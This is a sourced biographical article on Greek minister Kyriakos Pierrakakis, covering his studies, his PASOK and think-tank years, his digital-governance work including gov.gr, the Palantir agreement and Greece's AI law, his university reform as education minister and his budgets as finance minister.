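# The career of Kyriakos Pierrakakis, from policy research to the Eurogroup presidency

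## Who is Kyriakos Pierrakakis, and what did he do before he became a minister?

Kyriakos Pierrakakis, born in Athens on 8 August 1983, is a Greek politician trained in computer science and public policy. He has been Greece's minister of national economy and finance since 15 March 2025 and, since 12 December 2025, also president of the Eurogroup, the informal body in which the finance ministers of the euro countries coordinate policy. He entered government as minister of state and digital governance, serving from 9 July 2019 to 26 May 2023, and was education minister from 27 June 2023 to 14 March 2025. Athens voters elected him to parliament in 2023. Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the prime minister and leader of the centre-right party New Democracy, appointed him to all three ministries. Pierrakakis began his political career in PASOK, New Democracy's centre-left rival, and spent the four years before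 2019 at a think tank.

### The debt crisis and the two parties

His early career is hard to understand without the Greek debt crisis, which broke out in the aftermath of the global recession of 2007–2009 (Kalpadakis, 2022). The Greek state could no longer borrow on the markets at a rate it could afford. The other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lent it money on condition that it cut spending, raise taxes and rewrite its pension and labour laws. Greece went through three of these bailout programmes within eight years. In the summer of 2015, DW reported in *Creditors back in Greece*, the two sides were preparing to negotiate a package of up to 86 billion euros, and Greece had to pay the European Central Bank 3.2 billion euros by 20 August. Greeks called the lenders' representatives the troika, after the three institutions that sent them: the European Commission, the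 European Central Bank and the IMF.

Pierrakakis was rising through PASOK during the years when its voters deserted it. PASOK and New Democracy had taken turns governing Greece for some thirty years before the crisis. PASOK was in office when the crisis began and signed the first loan agreement. From 2012 the two old rivals governed together under New Democracy's Antonis Samaras. In September 2014 a hostile commentary in The Conversation, *The real reasons bailout talks took place in Paris*, described PASOK as having "almost vanished electorally" and put New Democracy eight points behind SYRIZA, the left-wing party that won the election of January 2015.

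### Studies

Pierrakakis studied computer science at the Athens University of Economics and Business from 2001 to 2005. He then took a Master in Public Policy at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government in 2007 and a Master of Science in Technology and Policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2009. These dates come from the Delphi Economic Forum's speaker biography, *Kyriakos Pierrakakis*. He ranked fourth among the students who entered his computer science department, according to *Why Europeans were captivated by Pierrakakis and the turnaround story* (Pagadakis, 2025), an admiring newspaper profile that gives the fullest account of his youth.

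His MIT thesis, *The sustainable growth paradigm* (Pierrakakis, 2009), was about economic growth and sustainability and had little to do with computers. He disagreed with scholars who dismiss sustainability as too vague to work with, and treated it as a problem of policy design in which technology, institutions, trade and social change affect one another. He began with the dominant models of economic growth and innovation and asked how growth affects sustainability. In this part he criticised gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces in a year, and examined the limits of a "GDP growth paradigm", the effects of growth on rich and on developing countries, and the relationship between growth and ecological collapse. He then set out the main theories of trade and of the international financial system, and their effects on sustainability. He closed with policy options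 and analytical tools that a government could use to move to a more sustainable economic model.

His supervisor was Nicholas Ashford, a professor of technology and policy who teaches sustainable development at MIT. In a comment on an essay about degrowth, Ashford declined to join the "doomsayers", but he thought the spread of "Northern-style growth" to poorer countries could outweigh anything rich countries achieve in time, and he wanted to design a different model for poorer countries to follow. In his thesis, Pierrakakis similarly criticises growth as countries now pursue it, while still looking for policy tools. This is a slightly unexpected start for a finance minister, though a master's thesis from 2009 is weak evidence of what he believes today.

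A 2010 biography, TEDxAthens' *Kyriakos Pierrakakis*, lists him as a doctoral candidate at the University of Oxford. His current official biographies, the Council of the EU's *Kyriakos Pierrakakis* and the European Commission's page of the same name, list the three degrees above but no doctorate.

### First jobs and the PASOK years

While still a student in the United States, he worked briefly at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank (in 2006, according to Pagadakis), and as an analyst at MIT's Center for Energy and Environmental Policy Research. He returned to Greece in 2009 and became chairman of the Institute for Youth, a body under the education ministry that dealt with youth entrepreneurship and innovation. He also advised Anna Diamantopoulou, a PASOK minister and former European commissioner. Pagadakis writes that he did so at the education ministry, while the Delphi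 Economic Forum and a biography from his think-tank years, the Thessaloniki Summit's *Pierrakakis Kyriakos*, name the development ministry. Diamantopoulou ran both between 2009 and 2012, so either account could be right. The Thessaloniki Summit also says he was innovation coordinator at Athens Information Technology, a research and education centre where, according to Pagadakis, he also taught.

Sources also disagree about when his party career began. Pagadakis writes that Pierrakakis joined PASOK at 16 and was the youngest delegate at its 2001 congress. Bonini (2025), in *Greece to lead Eurogroup*, dates his PASOK years from 2012. According to the Delphi Economic Forum, the party's ninth congress elected him to its political committee in 2012. Pagadakis gives 2013, and adds that Pierrakakis headed the policy unit under the party's leader, Evangelos Venizelos. In May 2014 he stood for the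 European Parliament on the list of Elia ("Olive Tree"), the alliance PASOK had formed for that election. He won 42,814 votes and came sixth on the list, but did not win a seat.

Several biographies say he was then part of the Greek team negotiating with the troika of lenders, but they give different dates. Bonini gives 2012–2013, though those years may refer to the coalition government under which he held the role. The speaker pages of the Thessaloniki Summit and the OECD, the latter titled *Kyriakos Pierrakakis*, give 2014. An energypress report from the time settles it in favour of 2014. After Venizelos, then deputy prime minister, met party officials, PASOK picked Christos Protopapas and Pierrakakis to travel on 3 September for talks in Paris. Gikas Hardouvelis, who led the delegation, was finance minister only from June 2014 to January 2015, so the trip must have been in 2014.

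Agence Europe's *Marathon talks in Paris ahead of troika mission* (2014) announced two days of meetings at the OECD's headquarters from 2 September, before a formal troika mission to Athens mid-month. The meetings would not cover Greece's financing needs after 2014 or the sustainability of its debt. According to EUbusiness' *Greece, troika lenders to meet in Paris in September*, an official close to the lenders had described them as preparatory talks, not a formal review of the loan programme, when Greece had to meet tough conditions for its next instalment of one billion euros.

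The Greek side wanted the lenders to be more lenient. It could cite primary surpluses, meaning that the government took in more than it spent before interest on its debt, though it had fallen behind on changes to social insurance and employment law, as To Vima (2014) noted. Pierrakakis was one of two party representatives in a delegation with many ministers, including Kyriakos Mitsotakis, then in charge of administrative reform. The talks were preparation for later ones. "Member of the negotiating team" is accurate, but it can suggest a larger role than these reports support.

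### diaNEOsis

After SYRIZA's victory in January 2015, Pierrakakis stepped back from party politics and became director of research at diaNEOsis, a new non-profit think tank in Athens. It publishes policy studies and opinion surveys and puts its data online for free. Dimitris Daskalopoulos, a businessman and honorary president of the Hellenic Federation of Enterprises, founded diaNEOsis and covers all its operating costs, according to diaNEOsis' *who we are*. On the same page, diaNEOsis says it has no link to a political party, a government or a business interest, a claim readers may want to weigh against its reliance on a single donor.

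Biographies tend to be vague about what he did at diaNEOsis. A later Thessaloniki Summit biography says he "produced an array of research papers" on economic growth and on what Greeks believe. But other people did the research and writing for the two best-known projects of his time there. diaNEOsis hired a polling company for one and a team led by a university professor for the other. A think tank's director of research has real influence over which questions it asks and whom it pays to answer them, but that is different from writing the papers.

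The first project was "What Greeks Believe", which was also the first survey diaNEOsis published. The polling firm GPO questioned a nationally representative sample of 2,500 people between 26 March and 24 April 2015, and two smaller studies supplemented the main one (diaNEOsis, 2017). A second phase followed in November. According to diaNEOsis, the survey was designed to study attitudes that change more slowly than voting intentions: how Greeks saw their country, what "being Greek" meant to them, and whether they held any lasting values. diaNEOsis planned to repeat the survey every year, and although later waves came at longer intervals, the repetition makes the series valuable. In 2015, 65.1 per cent of respondents agreed that citizens in Greece enjoy all the freedoms of a democracy; in 2019, the year Pierrakakis left, 55 per cent did, according to *What Greeks Believe 2024* (diaNEOsis,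 2024). In 2016, after the British vote to leave the European Union, only 8.6 per cent expected the Union to exist in its current form ten years later.

A separate survey of 1,200 people from the autumn of 2017 is more relevant to his next job. diaNEOsis conducted it with the World Values Survey, an international research project, and Greece's National Centre for Social Research. Universities, the Church, the armed forces, the police and the judiciary were the only institutions that more than half of respondents trusted. Well under 15 per cent trusted each of parliament, the parties, the media and the government, according to Greek Reporter.

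The second project was a study of electronic government, meaning the use of information technology by public bodies, which diaNEOsis published in March 2018. It covered problems that a digital minister would face. For *Ηλεκτρονική Διακυβέρνηση στην Ελλάδα* ("Electronic Government in Greece"), Spinellis, Vasilakis and colleagues (2018) interviewed citizens, civil servants and managers of technology companies. Citizens complained that websites and officials gave them conflicting information and that offices demanded unnecessary papers or ones they had already handed in. A request could take minutes or many months. People liked the state's walk-in service centres, largely because the staff there helped them through the procedures.

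Spinellis and colleagues traced the trouble to strategy, the structure of the administration, its working culture, and the way it bought and ran its systems. Governments planned from the top while separate bodies built systems from below without coordination. Ministries kept their own copies of the same data, which eventually no longer matched. Projects lost their funding once they were delivered, so ERMIS, the national portal that was supposed to be the backbone of the system, contained outdated information. The state had a digital strategy from December 2016, but a year later it had not produced the detailed implementation plan it had promised for early 2017.

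Their main proposal was to concentrate power in a Ministry of Digital Policy rebuilt around the digital transformation of the administration. It would control the electronic-government departments of the other central bodies and the agencies that carry out the projects. They wanted officials to simplify the law and redesign each procedure before putting it online, since digitizing a bad procedure would not fix it. They also wanted the state to buy services under framework agreements instead of turnkey systems, and to insist on open platforms and common data standards. Their proposed projects included a digital identity card, an electronic health record and a single online system for starting a business. They thought Estonia, the usual model, was a poor one to copy because its choices did not suit the structure and habits of Greek administration, and that a strong centre would suit Greece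 better.

Pierrakakis was director of research at diaNEOsis when the study appeared, but his contribution to it is unclear. Its authors state that the text reflects only their own views. They thank diaNEOsis as an organisation and about forty people by name, but he is not among those named.

Spinellis coordinated a sequel in 2021, diaNEOsis' *Η Ηλεκτρονική Διακυβέρνηση στην Ελλάδα στη Μετα-κορωνοϊό Εποχή* ("Electronic Government in Greece in the Post-Coronavirus Era"). By then Pierrakakis, diaNEOsis' former director of research, had been the responsible minister for about two years. In the sequel, diaNEOsis wrote that the 2018 study had described in detail many of the measures the pandemic had made urgent, and that the state had already planned them. The study may have served as a blueprint, but it is equally possible that it wrote down what most specialists already wanted, since the 2016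 strategy had also called for simpler procedures and systems that could exchange data. diaNEOsis also repeated the old verdict almost word for word, citing costly and slow services, complicated procedures, bureaucracy and opacity.

### A paper of his own

In 2019, Pierrakakis published an academic article with his former boss. *Work Values in Politics* (Diamantopoulou and Pierrakakis, 2019) examines how Greek work values were perceived and publicly debated in other European countries, such as Germany, Slovakia and Finland. The two argued that these perceptions and debates harmed both the lenders' design of the bailout programmes and Greece's implementation of them, with political consequences for the whole eurozone.

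There is little doubt that stereotypes about lazy southerners circulated during the crisis. It is harder to show that they affected the terms of a loan, because lenders with their own money at risk had other reasons to be strict, and a single case offers little to compare against. Both authors had also taken part in the politics of the crisis: Diamantopoulou had sat in the cabinet during the first programme, and Pierrakakis had gone to Paris for PASOK. The article is still the best guide to how Pierrakakis understood the crisis just before he took office. He thought the lenders' opinion of Greece could itself make a bailout worse.

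### From PASOK to Mitsotakis

By the time the article came out, he had changed sides. Pagadakis writes that a mutual friend had introduced him to Mitsotakis around 2012, and that the two exchanged warm words on camera in May 2014 when they met by chance in a television studio. Their parties were governing together at the time, so Pagadakis's account of a friendship across opposing camps overstates the distance between them. The two men talked at more length in Paris that September.

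Mitsotakis became leader of New Democracy in January 2016, and Bonini writes that Pierrakakis left PASOK for New Democracy the same year. According to Pagadakis, Mitsotakis read diaNEOsis' studies carefully, looking for material for his party's programme. Pierrakakis became his informal adviser. Pagadakis writes that Pierrakakis was 35 at the time, which would make it August 2018 at the earliest, while he was still at diaNEOsis.

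Private advice from the director of research to the leader of the opposition fits awkwardly with diaNEOsis's promise to have no link to any party, even if the advice did not affect what the think tank published. Politicians could read its studies without raising the same concern, because anyone could download them.

Some months before the 2019 election, Pierrakakis drew up a plan for the digital transformation of Greece. New Democracy won on 7 July, and two days later he took charge of digital governance, although he had no seat in parliament and had never run a ministry. In that post he launched gov.gr, the state's single website for public services, in March 2020.

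## What did he build as Minister of Digital Governance, and how well did it work?

Pierrakakis took over a newly reorganised Ministry of Digital Governance. He told HKS Magazine, published by his old school at Harvard, that the government brought its separate IT departments "under a single roof" on the Tuesday after the election. Before the vote, he had recruited a team from the civil service, universities and start-ups. The ministry's *Digital Transformation Strategy 2019-2023* (2019), marked as a first draft, dates from the month of the election.

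### What the ministry controlled

His most useful acquisition was the General Secretariat for Public Administration Information Systems, which ran the tax system's computers and had until then belonged to the finance ministry. Most adults in Greece file a tax return online, so they already had a username and password that the state could reuse for other services. The ministry also had secretariats for telecommunications and for simplifying procedures. It supervised the land registry, the state technology company GRNET, which builds many public applications, and Information Society, a company that manages IT projects for other public bodies. Law 4623, published on 9 August 2019, gave the new arrangement a legal basis. According to the European Heritage Hub, it also provided for a national centre to preserve Greek research and cultural content in digital form.

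Most other registries stayed where they were. The interior ministry kept the civil register, for example, and the independent tax authority kept the register of taxpayers. But Pierrakakis told HKS Magazine that the minister received a veto over all the state's digital procurement and the power to make all its datasets work together. These powers addressed the uncoordinated systems and duplicate data that the 2018 diaNEOsis study had criticised. The veto let him stop another ministry from spending its own budget on a system that would not connect to the rest. He could also use his power over datasets to have one office's computer look up a fact in another office's registry, so that citizens no longer had to carry certificates between them.

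His pre-election plan grew into the "Digital Transformation Bible", a public list of more than 440 projects to be completed by 2025. The European Union's pandemic recovery fund later provided much of the money for the larger projects. One project to upgrade the state's central cloud computing cost 109.1 million euros, of which the fund paid 88 million, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*.

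### How gov.gr works

The government had planned a single portal, gov.gr, before the COVID-19 pandemic. Law 4635/2019 provided for it, as the European Commission's *Digital Public Administration Infographic 2020* (2020) notes. The pandemic made the work more urgent, because offices had to close to the public in March 2020 while people still needed documents from them. Pierrakakis says this weakened the resistance he had met inside the administration.

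The solemn declaration is a good example of what changed. Greek offices routinely ask for this signed statement that certain facts are true, which carries criminal penalties for lying. Before gov.gr, a citizen filled in a paper form, took it with an identity card to a walk-in service centre or police station, waited for an official to certify the signature, and delivered the form to the office that had asked for it.

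On gov.gr, users log in with their tax username and password or their online banking login. The site fetches their name and other details from the state's records and asks them to check them. The user then types the statement and confirms it with a one-time code sent by text message. The login and the code replace the official who used to watch people sign. The site produces a document with its own verification code, which the user can e-mail or print. Whoever receives it can enter that code on gov.gr and compare the document with the state's copy.

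Prescriptions changed in a similar way at about the same time. Doctors already entered them in a national electronic system, but patients still carried a printout to the pharmacy. The ministry removed this last paper step from a system that others had built years before. Patients who signed up for the paperless version received the prescription's number by text message or e-mail, and the pharmacist used it to call up the prescription.

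### Vaccination, the Wallet and MyHealth

The vaccination booking system, which opened to the public in January 2021, relied on the same links between registries. People entered their social security number, and the system checked whether their age group was eligible and offered them a time at a vaccination centre. Pharmacies and the walk-in centres made bookings for people who did not use the internet. Pierrakakis says he is proudest of this system and gov.gr, though he describes the booking system as a joint effort with the health ministry, other authorities and the army, which handled the logistics.

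The Gov.gr Wallet followed in July 2022. This phone app holds digital versions of the identity card and driving licence for use inside Greece. Another app, MyHealth, lets patients see their prescriptions, referrals for tests and other medical documents. Both depend on the earlier work, since they can only be as reliable as the registries behind them.

### The figures

In the interview with HKS Magazine, Pierrakakis said that gov.gr had started with 500 services and had since tripled the number to more than 1,500. He also said that digital transactions had risen from 8.8 million in 2018 to 772 million in 2022, an "almost hundredfold leap". (The exact multiple is about 88.)

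The first pair of numbers is accurate, but the first version of gov.gr mostly gathered existing services in one place. The European Commission counted 507 at launch and described them as all the services the state then provided digitally. Pierrakakis's official biography at the Commission credits him with "over 1,500 new digital services", which would be right only if none of the original 507 were among them. About 1,000 is a safer figure for what he added, which is still a lot for a little over three years.

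The transaction figures are much harder to interpret, because he did not say what counts as a transaction. In a country of about 10.4 million people, the 2022 total of 772 million comes to roughly 74 per resident. People don't apply for that many certificates in a year, so the total must include small routine events, perhaps each prescription or each automatic check of a record. The 2018 total of 8.8 million cannot include everything the state did digitally that year, because Greeks were already filing some six million tax returns a year online and doctors were issuing far more electronic prescriptions than that. If the 2022 total counts prescriptions and the 2018 total does not, a good part of the increase comes from a change in the counting. Pandemic paperwork probably raised the later figure too. Use of digital services clearly grew a great deal, but the 88-fold increase is not reliable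 without a definition of a transaction.

Independent measures give a less dramatic picture. The European Commission's *Digital Government Infographic 2019* shows where he started. Greece scored 75 per cent for "user-centricity", roughly whether services are online and easy to use, 37 per cent for transparency, and only 16 per cent for "key enablers", shared tools such as electronic identity and forms pre-filled from registries. Gov.gr was meant to fix this last area, and the low score suggests that he had picked the right problem.

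The best-known ranking for these years is the European Commission's Digital Economy and Society Index, which combines internet connections, digital skills, business use of technology and public services. Greece came 27th of 28 countries in 2020 and 25th of 27 in 2022. The ranking is partly unfair to the ministry, since it uses data from a year or more earlier and depends partly on the skills of the whole population. Other countries were also improving. Still, Greece would have been expected to climb further if its digital state had really grown 88-fold. The Commission stopped publishing the overall ranking after 2022.

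His reputation abroad rose faster than the ranking did. In 2021 he became chair of the OECD's Global Strategy Group, where senior officials from member countries discuss the organisation's long-term direction. He chaired it again in 2024, by which time he was education minister. The Council of the EU's biography attributes both appointments to his record in digital governance.

### Old procedures and people offline

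Digital government is often criticised for putting bad procedures online without fixing them. The solemn declaration is open to this criticism. Gov.gr made it quick to produce, but citizens are often still declaring something that another part of the state already has on record. diaNEOsis also gave its unfavourable verdict in 2021, after gov.gr had been running for about a year.

The ministry legislated in stages to simplify procedures. A 2019 law set up a national simplification programme and an observatory to measure bureaucracy. The bill on emerging technologies that Pierrakakis brought to parliament in 2022 went further. It provided for public bodies to retrieve documents themselves through gov.gr, added the claim for maternity benefit to the digital declaration of a birth, and abolished the separate registers of males that local authorities had kept for conscription. Each of these measures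 removed a step, but they were not written into law until the third year of his term, and the text of the law doesn't show how many offices stopped asking for the paper documents.

A second complaint concerns people who cannot use the services at all. In the Commission's 2019 figures, half of Greeks had dealt with public authorities online, but only 24 per cent had submitted a completed form. The Greek Ministry of Digital Governance records that it took charge of the national coalition for digital skills in July 2019. It also set up a Digital Academy with free online courses, though these are of limited use to someone who has never been online. The walk-in centres, which stayed open, were more practical help. The 2022 bill on artificial intelligence and drones also provided for municipal police officers to certify signatures at people's homes, a sensible measure for housebound pensioners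 without smartphones.

### The Palantir agreement

The most serious criticism of his term concerns a contract he signed with Palantir, an American company that builds data-analysis software for armies, intelligence agencies and other large organisations. The ministry made the agreement on 24 March 2020, a day after the government banned all unnecessary movement and required people to get permission to go out, in many cases by text message. *The COVID-19 Pandemic as a Stress Test*, a legal study of Greek practice, treats those text messages and the tracking of patients as cases in which the state put heavy pressure on the protection of personal data.

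According to The Guardian's *Seeing stones*, Palantir offered Greece its software for free to help manage the pandemic, and the deal gave the company access to vast amounts of personal data. The government did not enter the agreement in the public procurement system, and the public did not learn of it for nine months. The government also did not carry out a data protection impact assessment, which European law requires before high-risk processing of personal data. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Eleftherios Chelioudakis, a data protection lawyer, thought the agreement appeared to give Palantir access to sensitive data.

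Greece had an old population and a weak health system, and by March 2020 Greeks had seen hospitals in northern Italy fill up. A minister could reasonably have decided that the software was needed at once. Urgency is a weaker defence of the extension in September. In a letter of 18 September, Palantir (2020) offered to extend the agreement by three months, to 23 December, with every other term unchanged, and Pierrakakis accepted on 24 September. By then he had had six months to commission the assessment and publish the contract.

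Palantir defended the partnership in December 2020 as "borne out of necessity", praised the ministry for helping to arrange it quickly and looked forward to broadening it "for years to come". A contract that permits access to personal data does not prove that the company's staff looked at identifiable records. An impact assessment would have set out which data the company could see and in what form. Without one, the worst suspicions are hard to confirm or dismiss. It is unclear whether the Greek data protection authority ever ruled on the agreement.

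### A law on artificial intelligence

Two years later Pierrakakis took a bill through parliament that required public bodies to assess certain AI systems before using them. Parliament debated it in plenary on 25 July 2022, and the government gazette published it as Law 4961/2022 two days later. Its rules on AI took effect on 1 January 2023, while the European Union was still negotiating its own AI Act. The law also covered internet-connected devices, delivery drones, blockchain contracts and 3D printing.

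Under the bill, a public body could use AI to make or support decisions affecting someone's rights only if a specific law allowed it and contained suitable safeguards. Before switching a system on, the body had to write an "algorithmic impact assessment" covering the system's purpose, the data it used, the risks to the people affected, and the expected benefit to society weighed against possible harm to particular ethnic, social or age groups. The body also had to publish basic facts about the system, keep a register of the systems it used, and make sure people could find out, in terms they understood, what a decision about them was based on. Suppliers had to deliver their systems in a form that let the public body study and improve them and publish the improvements.

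Private firms had fewer duties:

- Any firm using AI in decisions about hiring, evaluating or managing workers had to tell them before first using it, and give the factors on which the decisions rested. The same applied to digital platforms and the people who worked through them.
- Medium and large firms had to keep a register of the AI systems with which they profiled consumers or evaluated workers.
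- Medium and large firms also had to adopt a policy on the ethical use of data.

EY's *L. 4961/2022*, a summary of the enacted law, lists the same main duties. It adds that the labour inspectorate punishes firms that fail to inform workers, while the National Transparency Authority examines complaints about public bodies. The bill's article on registers and ethics policies had no penalty of its own, which makes it easier to ignore.

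The bill left larger gaps on the public side. It exempted the defence ministry, the ministry in charge of the police and the National Intelligence Service from its rules on AI decisions, although these are the bodies whose mistakes could harm people most. It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the Palantir agreement, because the assessment applied only to AI that made or supported decisions about people's rights, and the ministry could have argued that software for following an epidemic did neither.

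Pierrakakis described the law to HKS Magazine as part of "a culture of projecting our values through law". Its provisions on AI governance lasted about three and a half years. In June 2026, the ministry published a draft law for consultation that would apply the EU's AI Act and amend Law 4961/2022, Protothema (2026) reported. Parliament passed the bill on 16 July, according to iefimerida, and OECD's *Νόμος 4961/2022* records that Law 5321/2026 has replaced the earlier provisions.

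### The national AI strategy and the Daskalakis committee

Pierrakakis created offices and rules for a national AI strategy, but his ministry's progress on the strategy itself is harder to pin down. The Digital Transformation Bible promised a strategy written by a committee of academics and experts. According to the Greek Ministry of Digital Governance, it would lead to pilot projects, with possible uses including catching tax evaders, monitoring the movement of fuel and codifying legislation. OT's *Digital Gov minister* (2021) reported that Pierrakakis told the Athens Democracy Forum in September 2021 that Greece was ready to present a national plan. The 2022 bill then set up a committee, chaired by the digital minister and meeting every three months, to coordinate "the National Strategy" as though one existed. Yet the OECD describes a document from late 2024, three years after his announcement,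 as only the first phase of establishing such a strategy.

The 2024 document came from a different committee, set up by Prime Minister Mitsotakis. His office announced the advisory committee on AI on 19 October 2023, according to Greek Reporter (2023), and his decision of 16 January 2024 formally established it. Constantinos Daskalakis, a Greek computer scientist at MIT, chaired it. The other ten members were mostly academics, and none was a minister. They worked unpaid and reported directly to Mitsotakis. Pierrakakis had left the digital ministry five months before the announcement and was by then education minister.

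The committee presented its recommendations to Mitsotakis in November 2024, according to Protothema's *Six flagship projects for Artificial Intelligence in Greece* (2024). *A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation* (Daskalakis, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2024) proposed a new AI graduate school and research centre, an online platform for teaching AI, a collection of Greek-language data for training models, support for start-ups, a global forum on AI ethics and a better system for managing public data. Pierrakakis is not listed as an author or contributor. He may have been among the more than twenty unnamed government and state officials the committee interviewed, since one chapter concerns education, but there is no evidence that he had a larger role in the blueprint.

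Some of it reads as an indirect comment on his years at the digital ministry. Daskalakis and colleagues surveyed 21 AI start-ups with Greek operations or founders, and the firms rated the Greek government's policy below average in supporting their work. The sample was tiny, and the firms gave poor marks to almost everything except the country's skilled workers. The proposal on public data is more telling, because the committee wanted new units inside the government to catalogue the state's data and bring it into a common form five years after Pierrakakis had received the power to make all of it work together.

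## What did he change at the education and finance ministries?

Pierrakakis was education minister for just over twenty months from June 2023. His most important law there, Law 5094/2024, let foreign universities open branches in Greece and award degrees that the Greek state recognises. Greeks had argued for decades about private universities, which the constitution had kept out of the country.

### Foreign universities and Article 16

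Pierrakakis wrote an ordinary law that worked around Article 16 of the constitution, because amending the article would have required the agreement of two successive parliaments. Article 16 reserves higher education for fully self-governing public institutions, makes their professors public servants, and forbids private individuals to found universities. Before the law, foreign universities could work in Greece through affiliated private colleges, but these did not have the academic status of public universities, according to a briefing on the legal website Mondaq.

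The law lets a foreign university that is already accredited in its own country set up a non-profit branch in Greece as a separate legal entity, but it doesn't let anyone found a new private Greek university. The Greek authorities evaluate each branch before they license it. The legal argument was that such a branch belongs to an existing university abroad, and that EU law lets institutions from one member state establish themselves in another. To Vima called the law "landmark legislation" but also wrote that it "essentially bypassed" the constitutional prohibition. In the same article, the newspaper reported that the European Commission had given the law its approval in a written reply to two Greek members of the European Parliament from the Communist Party.

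The government argued that other EU countries already had private universities, and that branches would reduce the number of Greeks who leave to study abroad. Thousands of students and staff demonstrated outside parliament. They said the law would favour wealthy students and devalue degrees from public universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Greek court revokes licences for three foreign campuses* (2026). Professors added that public departments might have to close, putting academics out of work. Parliament passed the law in March 2024. New Democracy held 158 of the 300 seats and was never likely to lose the vote, though Times Higher Education calls it narrow.

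The dispute then moved to the Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court. Greek courts do not review a law in the abstract, so the opponents challenged two ministerial decisions that put it into effect. One opened the licensing procedure and the other named the organisations whose university rankings would count. The federation of university teachers and seven professors were among the first to file (Protothema, 2024). Representatives of private colleges also sued (ot.gr, 2025).

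In June 2025 the court announced that a majority of its judges had found the law constitutional, provided that the branches protect academic freedom and maintain high standards. Pierrakakis, by then finance minister, called the decision "historic". In its full judgment of 29 October, the court held that Greek judges must read the constitution in harmony with EU law, which gives a university from one member state the right to establish itself in another. It extended this right to universities from every country in the World Trade Organization (WTO), because the EU had signed the WTO's treaty on trade in services. Greece had not promised in that treaty to open its higher education to foreign providers, but it had promised to treat them no worse than Greek ones.

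The extension to the rest of the world is hard to defend, because a promise of equal treatment applies only to providers that a country has let in, and Greece had kept the right to let in none. This matters in practice because the United Kingdom has left the EU, so British universities can no longer rely on the first part of the argument. Polymenopoulos, in *Greek High Court Upholds Law Allowing Private Universities*, counted twelve European universities that planned to open branches in October 2025, eleven British and one French. A strong minority of the judges dissented, partly over the trade treaty, but the judgment cannot be appealed.

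In August 2026, however, the same court annulled the operating licences and study programmes of three branches from the first wave, those of the University of York, Keele University and Anatolia College. The education ministry said the ruling concerned how officials had applied the law and left the law itself intact, and promised that no student would lose the academic year. York said it still expected its new students to start as planned.

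A month earlier, the ministry had licensed seven branches for the 2026–27 academic year. Four were newly approved: Georgetown University, Iowa State University, European University Cyprus and Roger Williams University, which will operate as "The American University of Greece". The other three, Université Sorbonne Paris Nord and the universities of Essex and Derby, were cleared to continue after a second evaluation.

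Pierrakakis is responsible for the law and for the start of the licensing process. Universities could apply between 2 January and 1 March 2025, and he left the ministry two weeks after the deadline. His successor, Sofia Zacharaki, was in charge when the first licences were issued. Most of the licensed branches were due to take their first students only in autumn 2026, so it is too early to say whether public departments will lose students to them.

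### Phones, online tutoring and the Onassis schools

His school policies met less opposition. The Council of the EU's biography lists a nationwide restriction on smartphones among his reforms. Pupils may bring a phone to school but have to keep it in their bag, and new regulations introduced stricter penalties for breaking the rules. It is unclear how evenly schools enforce the restriction, or whether it has changed how pupils learn or behave.

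Law 5128/2024 set up "digital tutoring", which provides free live and recorded online lessons in the subjects covered by the university entrance exams, and recorded lessons in all subjects from the fifth year of primary school. Many Greek families pay for private evening classes before those exams, which puts children from poorer homes and remote places at a disadvantage. The best sign of success would be families spending less on private classes, but there is no evidence of that so far.

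The ministry also reported installing 36,264 interactive whiteboards and appointing 10,000 permanent teachers for the 2024–25 school year. These are large numbers for a country of Greece's size, but they don't measure whether pupils learned more.

Law 5174/2025 created the Public Onassis Schools, 11 lower and 11 upper secondary schools in areas with social and economic difficulties. They remain state schools, with support from the Onassis Foundation, a large Greek charity. Pierrakakis left the ministry before any opened, so their results will mostly reflect the work of his successors.

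### The budget he inherited

Mitsotakis moved Pierrakakis to the finance ministry in a reshuffle on 14 March 2025. Pierrakakis replaced Kostis Hatzidakis, who became deputy prime minister. Two weeks before the reshuffle, huge crowds had protested on the second anniversary of the Tempi rail crash, which killed 57 people, and the government had since survived a vote of no confidence.

Hatzidakis left him a budget in very good condition. In 2024 the government ran a primary surplus of 4.8 per cent of GDP and, after interest payments, an overall surplus of 1.3 per cent. Public debt had been falling quickly from a peak of 209 per cent of GDP in 2020.

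Pagadakis credits Pierrakakis with helping to achieve the 2024 surplus, but Pierrakakis was education minister for the whole of that year. His earlier work on the state's computer systems may have made tax evasion a little harder, but nobody has measured how much this contributed, and credit for the surplus belongs to Hatzidakis and the taxpayers. Hatzidakis also prepared the 2025 budget, so the 2026 budget is the first that Pierrakakis both drew up and carried out.

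### What he did with the money

On 22 April 2025, just after the 2024 results came out, Pierrakakis announced three permanent measures. The state would refund one month's rent a year to eligible tenants. It would pay 250 euros a year to low-income pensioners, uninsured elderly people and people with disabilities. Public investment would rise by 500 million euros a year. He and Mitsotakis chose the measures, but the surplus Pierrakakis had inherited made them affordable. The individual sums are modest, since 250 euros a year is about 21 euros a month.

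The larger change was the tax reform, which the government announced in September 2025 at the Thessaloniki International Fair, where Greek prime ministers present their economic plans each year. Protothema (2025) and Parapolitika reported that it was the main part of a 1.76-billion-euro package for 2026 and was aimed at the middle class, young people and families with children. From January 2026, income tax rates on most middle incomes fell by two percentage points, with bigger cuts for parents. People aged 25 or under stopped paying income tax on earnings of up to 20,000 euros.

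Pierrakakis also continued earlier ministers' policy of repaying debt early, under which Greece had finished repaying the IMF in 2022, two years ahead of schedule. According to thetimes.gr's *Greece's Budget Forecasts 2.4% Growth, Debt Reduction* (2025), the government committed itself to making early repayments from its primary surpluses and cash reserves. Early repayment saves interest and reassures lenders. Repaying from cash reserves lowers the usual measure of debt, but the state is no richer because it also has less cash.

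### How 2026 turned out

Pierrakakis submitted the 2027 budget to parliament on 20 November 2026. Its latest estimates for 2026 allow a first test of his forecasts from autumn 2025. Those forecasts come from Parapolitika and, for investment, from bankingnews.gr. The newer figures come from Xinhua's *Greece projects 2.3 pct economic growth in 2027* (2026) and, for the primary surplus, from the news site Sofokleousin.

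| | 2026, as forecast in autumn 2025 | 2026, latest estimate | 2027, budget forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Growth in investment | 10.2% | 7.7% | 7.9% |
| Primary surplus (share of GDP) | 2.8% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Public debt (share of GDP) | 138.2% | 135.8% | 128.5% |

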